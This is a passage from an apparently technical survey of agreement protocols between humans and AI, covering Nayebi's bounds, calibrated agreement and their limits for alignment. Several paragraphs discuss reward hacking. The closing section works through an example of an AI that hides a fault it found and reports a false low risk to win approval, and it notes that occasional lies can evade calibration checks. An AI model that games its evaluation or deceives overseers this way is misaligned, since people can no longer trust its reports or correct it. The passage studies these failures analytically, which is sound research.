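For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi extends Aaronson's trees of samples to many agents without a common prior. The bound on their running time is exponential in *N*²*D*, where *N* is the number of agents and *D* the number of states. For two agents and ε = 0.1, the base of the exponential is at least 400, so with ten states the bound is at least 400^40, or about 10^104.

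These figures reflect the method more than the difficulty of agreeing. For two agents who share a prior, with ε = δ = 1/2, the published version estimates about 10^(10^13) calls to the sampling and evaluation routines. The preprint gave about 10^(2.6 × 10^10) for this case, and Aaronson's analysis of essentially the same problem gives about 10^11,000.

The messages in this model include random noise, which Nayebi presents as a simple way to represent obfuscated intent. But when ε is 0.1, the noise changes a report by at most 0.0025, which is far too little to represent a lie.

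The published version also claims that reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable". The supporting theorem considers two agents whose priors differ by a very small amount ν, for example in the weight they give to one rare state. If they can learn about each other's priors only by drawing random samples, they need at least about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. For some priors, ν is about *e*^−*D*, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states, *D*. Nayebi argues that any feasible amount of sampling will therefore miss some rare states where the loss is high.

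This argument assumes that the agents sample at random and that the states have no structure to guide a search. It also assumes that the losses in the missed states are large enough to outweigh their tiny probabilities, since two priors that close give almost identical expected values for any objective between 0 and 1. The theorem does not include a reward-seeking AI, so it shows that testing can miss dangerous states, but not that an AI will find and exploit them.

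*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the AI's incentives. It applies an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of their job that their employer cannot measure. If an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective, an AI optimised against it will shift effort toward the dimensions the evaluation measures.

Nayebi's practical advice, which does not depend on inevitability, is to aim tests at the states that matter most for safety. Ten thousand random tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing a state that occurs once in a million cases.

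### Calibration instead of rationality

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) listed two questions that Aaronson's theorem leaves open: when agents can reach agreement with efficient computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. Later that year, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) made progress on both by replacing Bayesian rationality with a weaker condition.

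In the main example, a doctor and a model see different information about a patient. The model predicts the chance of some outcome, the doctor responds with another estimate, and they alternate until their estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome, and the next day they discuss another patient.

Collina and colleagues require both sides to be *conversation-calibrated*. If the model is calibrated in this sense, the outcome occurs on 70 per cent of the days when the doctor says 60 per cent in a given round and the model replies 70 per cent. The condition depends only on the latest pair of numbers, not on the whole conversation, so an algorithm can enforce it efficiently. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy it automatically.

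If both sides meet this condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, which is 1,000 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1. The proof is similar but tracks the average squared error of the predictions. On the days in the example, this error is 0.22 for the doctor's 60 per cent and 0.21 for the model's 70 per cent. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the previous number by ε lowers the average squared error by ε². The error cannot fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare, and those that occur make the final prediction more accurate.

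The doctor can name a treatment instead of giving numbers. If both sides name the treatment they think best, and their choices meet a similar calibration condition, then after at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in this case, each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. This bound does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that is approximately calibrated against any partner. But no algorithm can make the human calibrated, so the guarantee still depends on assuming that they are. Both sides must also learn the actual outcome. In check-or-trust, a human who trusts the AI may not learn it, and then nobody can measure either side's calibration.

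Agreement can also leave information unused. Suppose a plan is safe exactly when two readings match, and each reading is equally likely to be high or low. If the human sees only one reading and the AI sees only the other, both put the chance of safety at 1/2. They agree immediately, although combining their readings would show whether the plan is safe. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends the work of Collina and colleagues to pooling what both sides know, under conditions that keep the computation tractable.

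### From agreement to alignment

Agreeing about a value does not determine how the players act. In check-or-trust, both players know every payoff, yet the AI cuts corners a quarter of the time at equilibrium. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can also require almost as much communication as sending a whole payoff table, whereas the number of messages needed to agree on an estimate, given a common prior, does not grow with the number of states.

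Nayebi points out that the framework can cover agreement on the best action, by using an objective that is 1 for that action and 0 for any other. But an AI can agree that complying is best for the human and still do something else. Nayebi avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is trying to match an objective the human already holds. The definition of agreement does not require this, because it is also met if the AI talks the human into a different view.

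All these protocols also assume sincere messages. In the earlier example of the plan with two tests, suppose that the human approves any plan with an estimated risk below 1/2 and that training rewards the AI for approval. The AI has found a fault but reports a risk of 1/6, as if it had not. The human, who found no fault, replies 0, and the AI then reports 0 as well. Their final messages match, although the AI's information implies a risk of 2/3.

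For this AI, lying is a best response to a human who believes its reports, since a report of 1/6 always wins approval. A human who expects the lie will ignore the report and so learn nothing from the AI. An AI that shares the human's reward would not have this reason to lie, but an alignment guarantee is supposed to establish that the reward is shared.

Calibration offers some protection when the outcomes become known. If the AI reports 1/6 every day when the true risk averages 1/2, the human will notice. But one lie in 1,000 reports changes the average by at most 0.001, so an AI could pass the calibration test and still deceive the human on the day it matters most.
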